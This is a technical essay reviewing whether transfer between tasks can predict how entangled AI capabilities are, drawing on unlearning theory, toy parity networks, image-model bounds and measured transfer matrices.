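# Predicting which AI capabilities are entangled from transfer between tasks

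## What it means for two capabilities to be entangled

The capabilities of an AI model are the kinds of task it can perform, such as translating French, solving equations or finding flaws in software. Developers sometimes want a model to lack one capability and keep the rest. For example, they may want it to write good software but be no use for breaking into other people's systems. A deliberate attempt to build such a model is called a *capability limit*. Its chance of success depends on how *entangled* the unwanted capability is with the wanted ones, which roughly means how much of the wanted ones is lost when the unwanted one is removed.

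A developer has to decide whether to try limiting a capability before knowing whether the limit is feasible. Training a large model twice, once with the limit and once without, would answer the question, but few developers would pay for that. A cheaper experiment is to train a model briefly on one task and measure how its score on another changes. This change is called *transfer*, and it is not yet known whether transfer can predict which limits are feasible.

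Interest in limiting what models can do owes much to proposals for narrow models. Around 2023, some AI safety researchers began to argue for "safely scoped" language models, which would know what their intended use requires and as little as possible beyond it. Part of the appeal was protection against unforeseen failures, since nobody can misuse an ability that a model lacks. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, added that narrow systems might be cheaper to run and easier to understand and verify. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, call the aim "capability shaping". Anthropic has experimented with training that would "differentially reduce" a model's cyber capabilities. However, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may reconstruct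 a removed capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it retains.

### The basic terms

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*, and uses them to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its *loss* on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over the text, so worse predictions give a higher loss. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the *gradient*, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Two tasks are in *gradient conflict* when their gradients have a negative dot product, so that a step that helps one harms the other. Developers first train a model on a huge general collection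 of text, which is called *pretraining*. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Loss is only a stand-in for capability, though often a necessary one. Rathi and Radford wanted models that were poor at medicine and good at biology. Their small models scored too low on exam questions for the results to be informative, so they compared those models by their loss on medical and biological research articles and used exams only for their largest models. Medicine was their *forget domain*, where the model should become weak. The *retain domain* is everything that should stay strong, and the *adjacent domain* is the part of it closest to the forget domain, in this case biology. Any drop in ability in the retain domain is *collateral damage*, and the size of that damage at a fixed level of forgetting is the *retain cost*.

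Developers can limit a capability before or after the model learns it. *Data filtering* removes forget-domain text from the training data before training. *Gradient masking* keeps the text but confines what the model learns from it to a small chosen set of weights. *Unlearning* changes the weights of a model that already has the capability. Barez and colleagues describe its goal as a system that no longer shows the unwanted knowledge but performs the same on unrelated tasks. This goal leaves out related tasks, which are the most at risk. *Relearning* is the return of a limited capability when someone trains the model further.

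### Entangled by which method, and how much

Whether two capabilities, such as chemistry and medicine, are entangled depends on the method a developer uses to limit capability A, the level to which A must fall, and the loss in capability B that is still acceptable. Let C(f) be the smallest loss in B that any setting of the method causes while bringing A down to level f. For a tolerated loss ε, A is separable from B when C(f) ≤ ε, and the two are entangled when C(f) > ε. Swapping A and B gives a different smallest loss, so the result may also change.

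How much removing one capability damages others can depend heavily on the unlearning method. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the knowledge to remove. They used gradient masking for a different share of the training steps in each model, which varied how separate biology was from the model's other knowledge. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model and measured the damage to the retained knowledge once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Under two of the methods, the models with the best-separated knowledge suffered about a quarter as much damage as the ordinarily trained model. Under the third, which pushes the weights away from their starting values while training on retained text, the damage was only 1.3 times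 lower, and the error margins overlapped.

A method that scrambles the model's internal activity on forget-domain text raised the loss on retained text by only about a hundredth as much as the weight-pushing method did. A developer could therefore call biology separable under one method and entangled under another, even with the same model and the same two domains. The level of forgetting also has a sensible upper limit. Wybitul and colleagues stopped soon after the loss on biology passed that of a model trained without biology text, reasoning that any further rise reflects general damage rather than removal of knowledge.

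Wybitul and colleagues use "entanglement" slightly differently, to mean the structure that two domains share inside the network. Based on their evidence, shared structure is one cause of collateral damage. It is better to distinguish the cause from the outcome, because developers care about the outcome and shared structure may not be its only cause.

### Transfer, joint training and separability

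People often say that two tasks are "related" without saying how. At least three relations hide in that word, and they can come apart.

Transfer is the change in performance on B that training on A causes:

T(A→B) = score on B after training on A − score on B before.

Transfer has a direction, and it can be negative. Raw score changes can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty, so *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues, 2025) divides the change by the room left for improvement. For example, if the ceiling is 95, a rise from 90 to 93 closes 60% of the gap, while a rise from 40 to 50 closes only 18%. A table of these values for every ordered pair in a set of tasks is a *transfer matrix*. Transfer can also be measured by how much data a skill takes to learn. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*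 (2023) draws an arrow from one skill to another if training on an even mixture of both teaches the second with no more data in total than training on the second alone. The model then needs at most half as many examples of the second skill, so the examples of the first must be helping.

Joint-training affinity measures how learning two tasks, A and B, at the same time affects a network's performance on each. Researchers compare a network trained on both tasks with networks trained on one each. They often average the two effects, which discards any difference between A's effect on B and B's effect on A. In joint training, the tasks compete for the same weights, whereas in a transfer experiment it doesn't matter if the model forgets A while learning B. The two measures can therefore disagree. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*,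 found no correlation between them for a set of visual tasks.

A developer who wants to limit capability A needs to know whether removing it would harm capability B. Transfer experiments test whether training a model on A improves B, but removing A may not have the opposite effect. Counting on fingers helps a child learn to add, but an adult who lost the habit could still add perfectly well. Similarly, if A only helps a model learn B, transfer from A to B is large, but removing A later does not harm B. A transfer score does not distinguish this case from one in which B continues to depend on A and removing A would harm it.

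### Two forecasts from one table

Still, transfer is evidence of something shared, and it suggests two different predictions.

The *cost forecast* uses transfer from the capability being limited, A, to each capability being kept, B. If training on A improves B, then B probably draws on something that training on A builds, and a method that limits A by destroying that thing should also harm B. High transfer from A to B would then mean that limiting A does a lot of harm to B.

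The *return forecast* uses transfer in the opposite direction, from the kept capabilities to the limited one. If training on a kept capability B improves the limited capability A, a developer who keeps improving B also rebuilds A, and a filter that removes only A's data may not stop the model from learning A. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model without ever scoring its replies to check. In positions with several legal replies, its highest-rated legal reply matched the move actually played 64% of the time, against 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance, but about half of its probability still went to moves that ignored the check. Something similar seems to happen at full scale. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, a model the company had deliberately not trained on cyber tasks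 improved on them anyway.

To see how the two forecasts work, suppose a weak model scores 40 out of 100 in arithmetic, 20 in algebra and 30 in French vocabulary. A developer fine-tunes a separate copy on each subject and records how its scores change in the other two.

| Trained on | Arithmetic | Algebra | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | – | +25 | 0 |
| Algebra | +6 | – | 0 |
| French | 0 | 0 | – |

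Arithmetic is a prerequisite of algebra, so practicing it helps algebra a lot. Algebra exercises contain some sums, so they help arithmetic a little. Suppose a strong model scores 90, 80 and 85 in three subjects, and an unlearning method lowers one score at a time to 10.

| Limited to 10 | Arithmetic | Algebra | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 | 15 | 84 |
| Algebra | 88 | 10 | 85 |
| French | 90 | 80 | 10 |

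Removing arithmetic lowers algebra by 65 points, while removing algebra lowers arithmetic by only 2. The forecast ranked the damage correctly. The +25 transfer went with the 65-point drop, the +6 with the 2-point drop, and the zeros with almost no damage. If the developer tolerates a loss of 5 points, they can remove algebra and keep arithmetic but cannot do the reverse. If they tolerate only 1 point, neither removal is acceptable. A milder limit on arithmetic might still meet the 5-point tolerance, for example if lowering arithmetic only to 70 lowered algebra by 4 points.

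In the return forecast, the same +25 predicts how much algebra could recover after it is removed. The developer still wants a model that is good at arithmetic, and will probably train it on more arithmetic. If transfer works in the limited model as it did in the weak one, that training will raise algebra from 10 to 35. The limit on algebra does little damage to other capabilities, but it is also the most likely to wear off. French has no transfer in either direction, so a limit on it should last and do little damage to other capabilities.

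The developer measured the +6 in a model that could already do many sums, so it doesn't show that arithmetic, once removed, would return only slowly through algebra training. In a model that can do almost no sums, algebra exercises might restore arithmetic much faster, because hardly any of them can be solved without it. Limiting a capability changes the model, so a transfer value measured beforehand may no longer apply.

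### Why the forecasts could fail

Skills with nothing in common may share weights by accident. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of puzzles, each of which asks whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. The families used different bits, so knowing how to solve one did not help with the other. The researchers then deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore performance on one family's hardest puzzle with a little retraining. Often they could also partly restore performance on the other family's puzzle. The degree of entanglement varied strongly with the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. The puzzles had the same structure in every run, so a forecast based only on the tasks cannot predict this variation.

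Transfer scores may also measure the wrong thing, because a model can gain points by learning the answer format. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on identical content in four answer formats, such as a bare answer or a labelled data field. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training in one format raised accuracy in that format by 41 to 46 points but barely changed it in the other three. A zero in a transfer matrix is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share nothing, since even the same skill can fail to transfer between formats. Two tasks with the same answer format could also show transfer without any common skill, because changing only the format moved an untrained model's accuracy on a set of science questions by up to 70 points.

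The length allowed for an answer can reverse a result. When Gan and colleagues cut answers off early, fine-tuning seemed to raise one model's score on school mathematics problems from 1 to 14, but when they let the model finish, fine-tuning lowered its score from 24 to 14.5. They used short tasks and models with under ten billion parameters, so the size of the effects may differ in other settings. A developer can guard against this problem by scoring transfer in formats that the training never used.

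Harder to rule out is that the training taught the model nothing new and only brought out an ability it already had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before fine-tuning, and that both scores can rise afterwards. Their proposed measure adds up, over the training examples in order, how much worse the model predicted each answer on first sight than the finished model predicts new ones:

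EDL = Σᵢ [loss on example i before training on it − final test loss].

The sum stays small if a few examples are enough to bring an ability out, because the excess vanishes early, but it keeps growing if the model has to learn the task piece by piece. Donoway and colleagues develop the idea mainly through simplified mathematical models. In these models, learning an answer format also appears as a separate, short burst early on.

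The distinction affects both forecasts. Suppose fine-tuning on arithmetic improves algebra performance only because it prompts the model to work through problems it could already solve. Transfer is then high, but a forecast based on it overstates how much algebra performance would fall if arithmetic were unlearned. And if an unlearning method has only hidden a capability, a little training on almost any task might restore it, even tasks with no measured transfer to it.

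## What theory and toy networks predict

The cost forecast and the return forecast share the assumption that whatever makes one task help another also makes the two hard to separate. Elementary calculus shows that this is correct for a single, very small training step. It can fail over many steps, and experiments on tiny networks show some of the ways it does.

### A single small step

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of a model's losses on tasks A and B. A training step on A with step size η moves the weights by −η g_A. Over such a short distance the loss on B is almost a straight slope, so its change is the dot product of its gradient with the movement:

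change in loss on B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

If the dot product g_A · g_B is positive, the step on A also lowers the loss on B, which is positive transfer. The simplest way to unlearn A is gradient ascent, which takes the same step backwards. The loss on B then changes by +η (g_A · g_B), so unlearning A raises it by as much as training on A would lower it.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the loss gradients for tasks A and B are g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (1, 2). Their dot product is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. With a step size of 0.01, a training step on A lowers the loss on A by 0.10 and the loss on B by 0.05. A backward step, which removes A, raises them by the same amounts. A training step on B also lowers the loss on A by 0.05, because a dot product is the same in either order. The transfer from A to B, the transfer from B to A and the damage to B from removing A are therefore all 0.05. So when removing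 A does more damage to B, later training on B also tends to restore more of A.

The effect on the other task can still differ in size when the developer chooses the same amount of forgetting for A and B. Raising the loss on A by 0.10 raises the loss on B by 0.05. Raising the loss on B by 0.10 takes a larger step size, 0.02, because B has the shorter gradient, and it raises the loss on A by 0.10. To first order, the effect has the same sign in both directions, so if training on A helps B, training on B helps A.

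### The smallest possible retain cost

Gradient ascent is rarely the least damaging way to make a model forget. A developer can move the weights in any direction, including one that raises the loss on the forget domain while lowering it on the retain domain. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) worked out the least damage that any single step can do.

Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the forget and retain losses, and let k be their dot product. The step must raise the forget loss by at least Q, and it may be no longer than R, so that the straight-line approximation stays accurate. (If Q is larger than R|g_f|, no allowed step forgets enough.) The best step usually has two parts. One runs along g_f for a length of Q/|g_f|, which achieves exactly the required forgetting and changes the retain loss by kQ/|g_f|². The other spends the remaining length at right angles to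 g_f, where it doesn't affect forgetting, and goes downhill on the retain loss. Write g_⊥ for the part of g_r at right angles to g_f. By Pythagoras' theorem,

smallest change in retain loss = kQ/|g_f|² − |g_⊥| √(R² − Q²/|g_f|²).

The first term is damage and the second is repair. (When the gradients are strongly opposed, with k at or below −Q|g_r|/R, an ordinary training step on the retain data already forgets enough, and the retain loss falls by R|g_r|.) The retain loss has to rise when the damage exceeds the repair, which happens exactly when

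k > √(|g_r|² |g_f|² − Q² |g_r|² / R²).

If the gradients have length 1, k is the cosine of the angle between them. With R = 0.1 and Q = 0.06, forgetting uses a length of 0.06 and leaves √(0.01 − 0.0036) = 0.08 for repair. The threshold is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

| Cosine | Damage | Repair | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.080 | −0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.069 | −0.039 |
| 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |
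| 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.035 | +0.019 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0 | +0.060 |

When the cosine between two tasks' gradients is 0.5, training on either task helps the other a good deal, yet a developer can still make the model forget one while improving the other. Positive transfer therefore doesn't prove that limiting one capability will damage another. It still helps rank pairs of tasks by the damage to expect, because Chen and colleagues prove that, for gradients of fixed length, the smallest possible damage to the retained task never falls as k rises.

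The threshold also falls as the amount of forgetting, Q, increases, from 0.95 at Q = 0.03 to 0.44 at Q = 0.09. As Q shrinks toward zero, the threshold approaches 1, so a developer who requires very little forgetting at each step can at first avoid harming the other task unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

Forgetting is not "free" compared with using the whole step for the repair, which is ordinary training on the retain data. The developer could have done that training without forgetting anything, and it would have lowered the retain loss by 0.100. Forgetting and repair together lower it by only 0.039 at a cosine of 0.5, which leaves it 0.061 higher than it would have been without forgetting. Even at a cosine of zero, it ends up 0.020 higher.

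### What the theorem leaves out

Unlearning takes many steps, and k changes along the way. Its starting value can be misleading. If training had reached an exact minimum of the combined loss on forget and retain data, the two gradients, weighted by the amount of data behind each, would cancel. They would therefore point in opposite directions, so any small step that raised the forget loss would lower the retain loss. Every capability would then look easy to remove under the first-order theory. In an image classifier that Chen and colleagues tested, k rose as unlearning went on, and the gains shrank.

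Their algorithm handles this by recomputing the gradients at every step and stopping when k crosses the threshold, which a forecast made in advance can't do. Another toy study, *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), changed a second task gradually from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. Forgetting of the first task grew as the second became more opposed to it. The cosine between the gradients was more variable for tasks in between, and the study treats it as a local diagnostic rather than a full theory of forgetting.

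This approximation also omits curvature, the change in the gradient as the weights move. Chen and colleagues estimate that at their small learning rate, curvature changes the effect of one step by less than 1%. That is negligible for an algorithm that keeps recomputing the gradient, but it matters when someone measures the gradient once and extrapolates over thousands of steps. Even with recomputation, a version of the algorithm designed to improve the retained loss at every step made it slightly worse on the language model Llama 2 7B, until the researchers reduced the learning rate.

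Curvature can also create a cost where the dot product predicts none. Chen and colleagues derive a second version of their result in which the retain loss curves upward, and they drop the limit on step length. If the curvature has the same value λ in every direction, damage is unavoidable once

k > |g_r| |g_f| − λQ.

With gradients of length 1, Q = 0.06 and λ = 20, the threshold is −0.2. Two tasks with gradients at right angles have no first-order transfer, so they are above the threshold. For them, the forgetting part of the step adds 0.036 to the retain loss through curvature alone, and the best possible repair removes only 0.025.

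When a strong model has mastered task B, its weights are near a minimum of B's loss, where the gradient is close to zero. Training on A can then hardly improve B, so measured transfer is also close to zero. But unlearning A may still move the weights away from that minimum, which would raise B's loss, steeply in some directions.

The third omission is direction. A dot product is the same in both directions, but measured transfer often isn't. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight types of exercise from one collection of neuroscience papers and fine-tuned language models on many mixtures of them, each with 6,000 examples. On Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, replacing an average exercise type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 points, while replacing an average type with multi-hop questions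 lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The effects in the two directions clearly differed in 14 of the 28 pairs of types and had opposite signs in 3. For a model from another family, these counts were 13 and 4.

Differences in gradient length could explain why one direction is stronger, but they can't explain opposite signs. Curvature can. To second order, the change in the loss on B after a step on A is

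−η (g_A · g_B) + ½ η² (g_A · H_B g_A),

where H_B is a matrix that describes how the loss on B curves. The reverse direction has the same first term, but its second term contains B's gradient and A's curvature. Longer training adds further differences, because practice on one task may build something that the other can use. *Task2Vec* (2019), a method for representing tasks as vectors, drew a practical conclusion from the same asymmetry: a symmetric distance captures how alike two tasks are, but suits the choice of a model to transfer from badly.

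### Damage close to the forget set

Chen and colleagues use a single average gradient for everything the model should keep, which can hide a large loss in the adjacent domain. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out how the damage spreads over individual examples. They measure damage relative to a model retrained without the forgotten data, so a loss that retraining would also have caused doesn't count.

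Their simplest case is linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features. They assume that features and noise follow normal distributions, that examples outnumber features, and that the developer removes a single example by gradient ascent. Each step moves the weights along the features of the removed example, x_f, so the prediction for a retained example x_q shifts in proportion to the overlap x_q · x_f. The expected increase in squared error on x_q grows with the square of that overlap, apart from a term that shrinks as the data set grows. Ignoring that term, an overlap of 0.9 adds nine times as much error as an overlap of 0.3.

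Squaring removes the sign, so an overlap of −0.9 is as bad as one of +0.9. In the first-order theory the sign matters, and opposed gradients are beneficial. The two results are compatible because, in a well-fitted linear regression, the first-order effects cancel on average and the squared ones remain. The first-order effects cancel because each example's gradient is its features multiplied by the model's current error on it, and those errors are as likely to be positive as negative.

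Dolgova and Stich also analyze random labelling, which trains the model on arbitrary answers for the forget examples. Here they assume a simple classifier with more features than examples. The damage to a retained example depends on how much of its features can be built from those of the forget examples. Further training on the retain data repairs the predictions on that data, but not necessarily on new examples nearby, so a developer who checked only the examples used for the repair would miss any remaining damage.

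They found the same pattern in a real image classifier after removing half of its training pictures of couches. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points across all retained training pictures, but by 33.1 points on the remaining couches. A gentler method, which relabels the removed pictures using a small model trained on their nearest retained neighbors, lowered accuracy on the remaining couches by 2.2 points. It also led to more forgetting, with 53% accuracy on the removed couches, compared with 69% after gradient ascent and 47% after full retraining. So closeness to the forget set indicated where the damage would fall, but the amount of damage depended heavily on the method. The experiments cover only image classifiers and the removal of particular examples, which is narrower than removing a capability.

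### A bound for image models

Better methods may not always be able to avoid the damage. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower limit on it for models that draw pictures from text prompts. A developer might want such a model to stop drawing horses and continue to draw donkeys. Prompts about a concept produce internal activity that fills some region of the space of possible activity. Let s be the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target, and let D be the average distance by which the edit shifts the activity for other concepts. Then

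D ≥ s (1 − ε) / L,

where L is the most by which the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of shift. If the regions overlap at all, removing the target perfectly must move something else.

The result assumes that a small shift in activity produces only a small change in what the model draws, and that the edit moves every point in the target's region by some minimum distance. A filter that discarded finished pictures of horses would escape the bound because it moves no points. The proof also converts a share of the target's region into at least an equal share of all prompts about other concepts. This is a strong assumption, because most prompts about castles or cars produce activity nowhere near the horse region. D measures movement rather than bad pictures. L limits how much harm a shift can do, but a shift may be harmless.

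The evidence fits the general pattern better than these gaps might suggest. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen removal methods, and none averaged both above 90% on removing the target and above 80% on preserving its neighbors. They estimated s at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. Under STEREO, one of the most aggressive methods, neighboring concepts shifted by an average of 76 for castles and 257 for dogs, almost exactly in proportion to s. Neighbor preservation was 32 for castles and 2 for dogs, on a scale where the unedited model scores 100.

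Unlike a dot product, s depends on the order of the two regions. A small region that lies wholly inside a large one has a share of 1, while the large region may have a small share. The value of s also depends on when researchers measure it during drawing. At an earlier stage, the estimate for castles was 0.77 instead of 0.27, although the ranking of concepts changed little. The researchers tested only objects, not artistic styles or harmful content.

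### Puzzles built from other puzzles

Dot products and overlapping regions describe a model at one moment, so they don't explain how two capabilities became entangled. Michaud and colleagues studied this with an artificial task in which the experimenter decides which skills build on which.

The input is a row of zeros and ones. The first few are control bits, which select a puzzle, and the rest are task bits. Each basic puzzle has its own separate set of task bits. The answer is 1 if that set contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. When several control bits are on, the network must count the ones in all the selected sets together. For example, suppose there are three basic puzzles with three task bits each, and the task bits are 110 010 111. If the first two puzzles are selected, their sets contain three ones in total, so the answer is 1.

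| Control bits | Task bits to count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 110 010 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | 110 010 111 | 6 | 0 |

The last two rows are composite puzzles. A network that can already solve the parts can easily solve a composite by checking whether an odd number of the parts' answers are 1. Without those answers, a composite is very hard to solve, because a network that counts all the right bits except one does no better than chance. Michaud and colleagues call the task *compositional multitask sparse parity*.

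The main experiment had 64 task bits and four basic puzzles of four bits each, so the composite of all four covered 16 bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four basic puzzles and the composite, and 27 of them learned the composite within two billion examples, most of those within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Only a fifth of the mixture was composite, so the networks trained on the composite alone saw far more composite examples than the ones that learned it from the mixture.

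The likely explanation is that a network first learns to compute the parts in one layer and then combines them in the next. Networks with two hidden layers (stages of computation between input and answer) learned faster than networks with one, of which 19 out of 40 succeeded. But the shallower networks also gained from practice on the parts, so combining them across layers can't fully explain the benefit. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that developers often train good specialist systems, such as those for self-driving cars, on narrow data.

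Another weakness of the design is that a parity of parities is just one larger parity, so a network could in principle count all 16 bits at once without computing the smaller parities. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) uses a stricter version that combines small parities through NAND, which outputs "true" unless both inputs are true. The order of combination then generally changes the answer, so the puzzle can't be reduced to a single count.

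Transfer from the parts to the composite is very large. Transfer the other way is presumably close to zero, since a network trained on the composite alone learns nothing that could transfer. At the start of training, the gradient dot product would probably have missed the benefit of learning the parts first. The parity of 16 random bits gives an untrained network almost no gradient, so its dot product with the gradient of any part should be tiny, and the parts help only after the network has learned them.

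The experiment is direct evidence about data filtering. A developer who left the basic puzzles out of the training data would also lose the composite, and the large transfer from parts to composite would have correctly predicted that loss. The evidence about unlearning is weaker. If a trained network uses the parts to compute the composite, destroying the parts should destroy the composite. But an unlearning method might cut only the route from a part to the network's output. The network would then fail the basic puzzle while still computing the answer internally, and a little retraining could restore the ability.

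### Sharing by accident

The networks trained on two unrelated families of puzzles isolate a different cause. Pruning them for one family often left the other partly recoverable. Each family had three basic puzzles and their composite. Michaud and colleagues ranked the neurons by how much deleting each one changed the loss on the first family's composite, deleted the least important first, and then retrained for 1,000 steps. That is far too few steps to learn a composite from scratch, so any recovery had to come from machinery that survived the pruning. Some neurons mattered for puzzles in both families. In other networks, which differed only in size or random seed, the harshest pruning removed the second family and retraining did not restore it.

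This kind of sharing was reversible. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the first composite and added a penalty called the *group lasso*:

penalty = λ × Σ over neurons of √(sum of the squares of that neuron's weights).

The penalty on a neuron is zero only if all its weights are zero, so training tends to set all the weights of some neurons to zero and concentrate the useful computation in the rest. After 10,000 such steps, the researchers could prune more neurons without harming the first composite, and they could not recover the second at any level of pruning. The extra training included only the first composite, so it did not protect other skills. This method suits a developer who wants a narrow specialist, but one who wants a broad model that lacks one skill would have to protect all the others at the same time.

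Similar sharing seems to occur in language models. When Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 1B into a smaller model specialized for Python code, deleting neurons at random worked about as well after retraining as deleting those ranked least important for Python. The knowledge of Python was apparently not in a separate set of neurons, or at least not in one that the ranking could find.

Results on an older version of the puzzle suggest that a transfer experiment would often miss accidental sharing. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied puzzles with only one control bit on at a time, so that none builds on another. They solved a simplified model exactly. Its loss splits into one term per skill, and for a given amount of training, progress on a skill depends only on that skill's share of the examples. After they adjusted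 one constant using a single skill, the model predicted when a real two-layer network would acquire each of five skills. Practice on one puzzle therefore seems to do little for the others. But the simplified model gives every skill its own weights, while a real network can reuse weights across skills, so its skills can develop almost independently and still end up in the same neurons.

A transfer matrix for such puzzles would contain values near zero, so it would wrongly predict that removing one family does not harm the other. It would also fail to predict the second family's return. That family came back because some of its machinery had survived, even though training on the first family had not helped the network learn it.

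Accidental sharing should instead show up as harm to the other task. If a network can already solve B, and some of B's neurons also serve A, then more training on A will change those neurons' weights and probably make B worse. To detect this, a developer would have to test the model they intend to limit after it has learned both tasks, and treat a large drop in B as a warning, just like a large gain. The squared overlap in linear regression also supports this. The test is imperfect because further training on A may change different weights than unlearning A would.

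Researchers could repeat a transfer measurement in networks that differ only in their random seed. Help that appears with every seed would reflect how the tasks depend on each other, while effects that appear with only some seeds would reflect chance features of particular networks. Repeating the measurement takes little compute for networks with about 25,000 weights, like those in the parity experiments. But the developer of a large language model usually has only one trained network, and a forecast based on other models can't account for that network's chance features.

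## Measured transfer between tasks

To build a transfer matrix, researchers train a separate copy of a model on each task and test every copy on all the others. They then normalize the score changes to make tests of different difficulty comparable. The row for an unwanted capability shows how training on it affects every other task, which helps predict what else removing it would harm. Its column shows how training on each of the other tasks affects it, which helps predict whether it would return after later training.

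### Matrices for vision tasks

The best-known early matrix covers 26 vision tasks, such as estimating depth (how far away each point in a picture is) or surface normals (which way each surface faces). In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) collected 4 million indoor images, each with an answer for every task, so differences between tasks could not come from differences between pictures. They trained one network per task and froze its encoder, the part that turns an image into internal features. They then trained a small "readout" network to solve a second task from those features, using 8 to 120 times less data. If the readout worked well, the features learned for the first task contained what the second task needed, in an easily usable form. They trained about 3,000 readouts, some of which combined features from several tasks, and the project used 47,886 hours of GPU time.

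Each task had its own measure of error, so Zamir and colleagues normalized the results by comparing sources in pairs. For each target task, they counted how often the readout from one source beat the readout from another on the same test image, then converted the counts into scores that add up to 1. If there are only two sources and one wins on 80% of images, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, whether both readouts are excellent or both are useless. The scores rank sources well but don't show the size of the transfer, which a developer who can tolerate only a certain loss needs to know.

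Even in this early work, transfer depended on direction. Features learned for surface normals were more useful for depth than depth features were for normals, even though normals can be calculated from depth. The results barely changed with different network designs or amounts of data. For two target tasks, the ranking of sources also correlated at above 0.8 with rankings on outside image collections. Still, Zamir and colleagues caution that their results are in principle specific to the models and data they used.

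Sachdeva and colleagues preserve size by dividing each change by the room left for improvement, a measure they call the *Perfection Gap Factor* (PGF):

PGF = (score after training − score before) / (ceiling − score before).

They illustrate it with three invented tasks:

| Task | Before | After | Ceiling | Raw change | PGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 93 | 95 | +3 | 0.60 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 95 | +10 | 0.18 |
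| C | 98 | 97 | 99 | −1 | −1.00 |

The paper reports −0.50 for task C, which would be correct if the ceiling were 100. With a ceiling of 99, the formula gives −1.00. Either way, a one-point drop near the ceiling looks as serious as a large change elsewhere. The PGF can't exceed 1, but on a test of 200 questions it can fall as low as −199. A strong model scores near the ceiling on many tasks, so a developer who averages PGF values could mistake a few wrong answers for severe damage.

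Sachdeva and colleagues applied the measure to 13 perception tasks and three sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters), an open-weight model that reads both images and text. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and repeated everything with four random seeds. Average positive transfer grew with model size, while negative transfer showed no consistent trend. The largest groups of tasks that all helped one another had three or four members in the two smaller models, while one group in the largest model had nine.

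Some transfer effects changed sign with model size. Recognizing art styles, counting objects and judging spatial relations all harmed one another in the 3-billion-parameter model but helped one another in the 32-billion-parameter model. A developer who measured transfer only in the smaller model would have predicted the wrong sign for all three pairs in the larger one. By contrast, stopping the 3-billion-parameter model's training a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through changed the size of the transfer but largely preserved its structure.

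The matrix was also useful for choosing training data. Sachdeva and colleagues pretended to have no data for a task and trained the middle-sized model on the tasks that transferred best to that task. This worked better than training on random mixtures, and for two tasks it worked better than training on the task itself. They call the experiment preliminary, and it tests only whether the matrix can find training that helps. All the tasks were multiple-choice, so some of the shared gain could have come from practice with that format.

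### Math, code, science and logic

Most of the recent matrices for language models use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles were of 36 other types. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

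| Trained on | Math | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Math scores rose by at least 18 points whichever task the model was trained on, and training on logic problems raised them almost as much as training on math problems. Logic and puzzle scores each rose much more from training on the same task than from training on any other.

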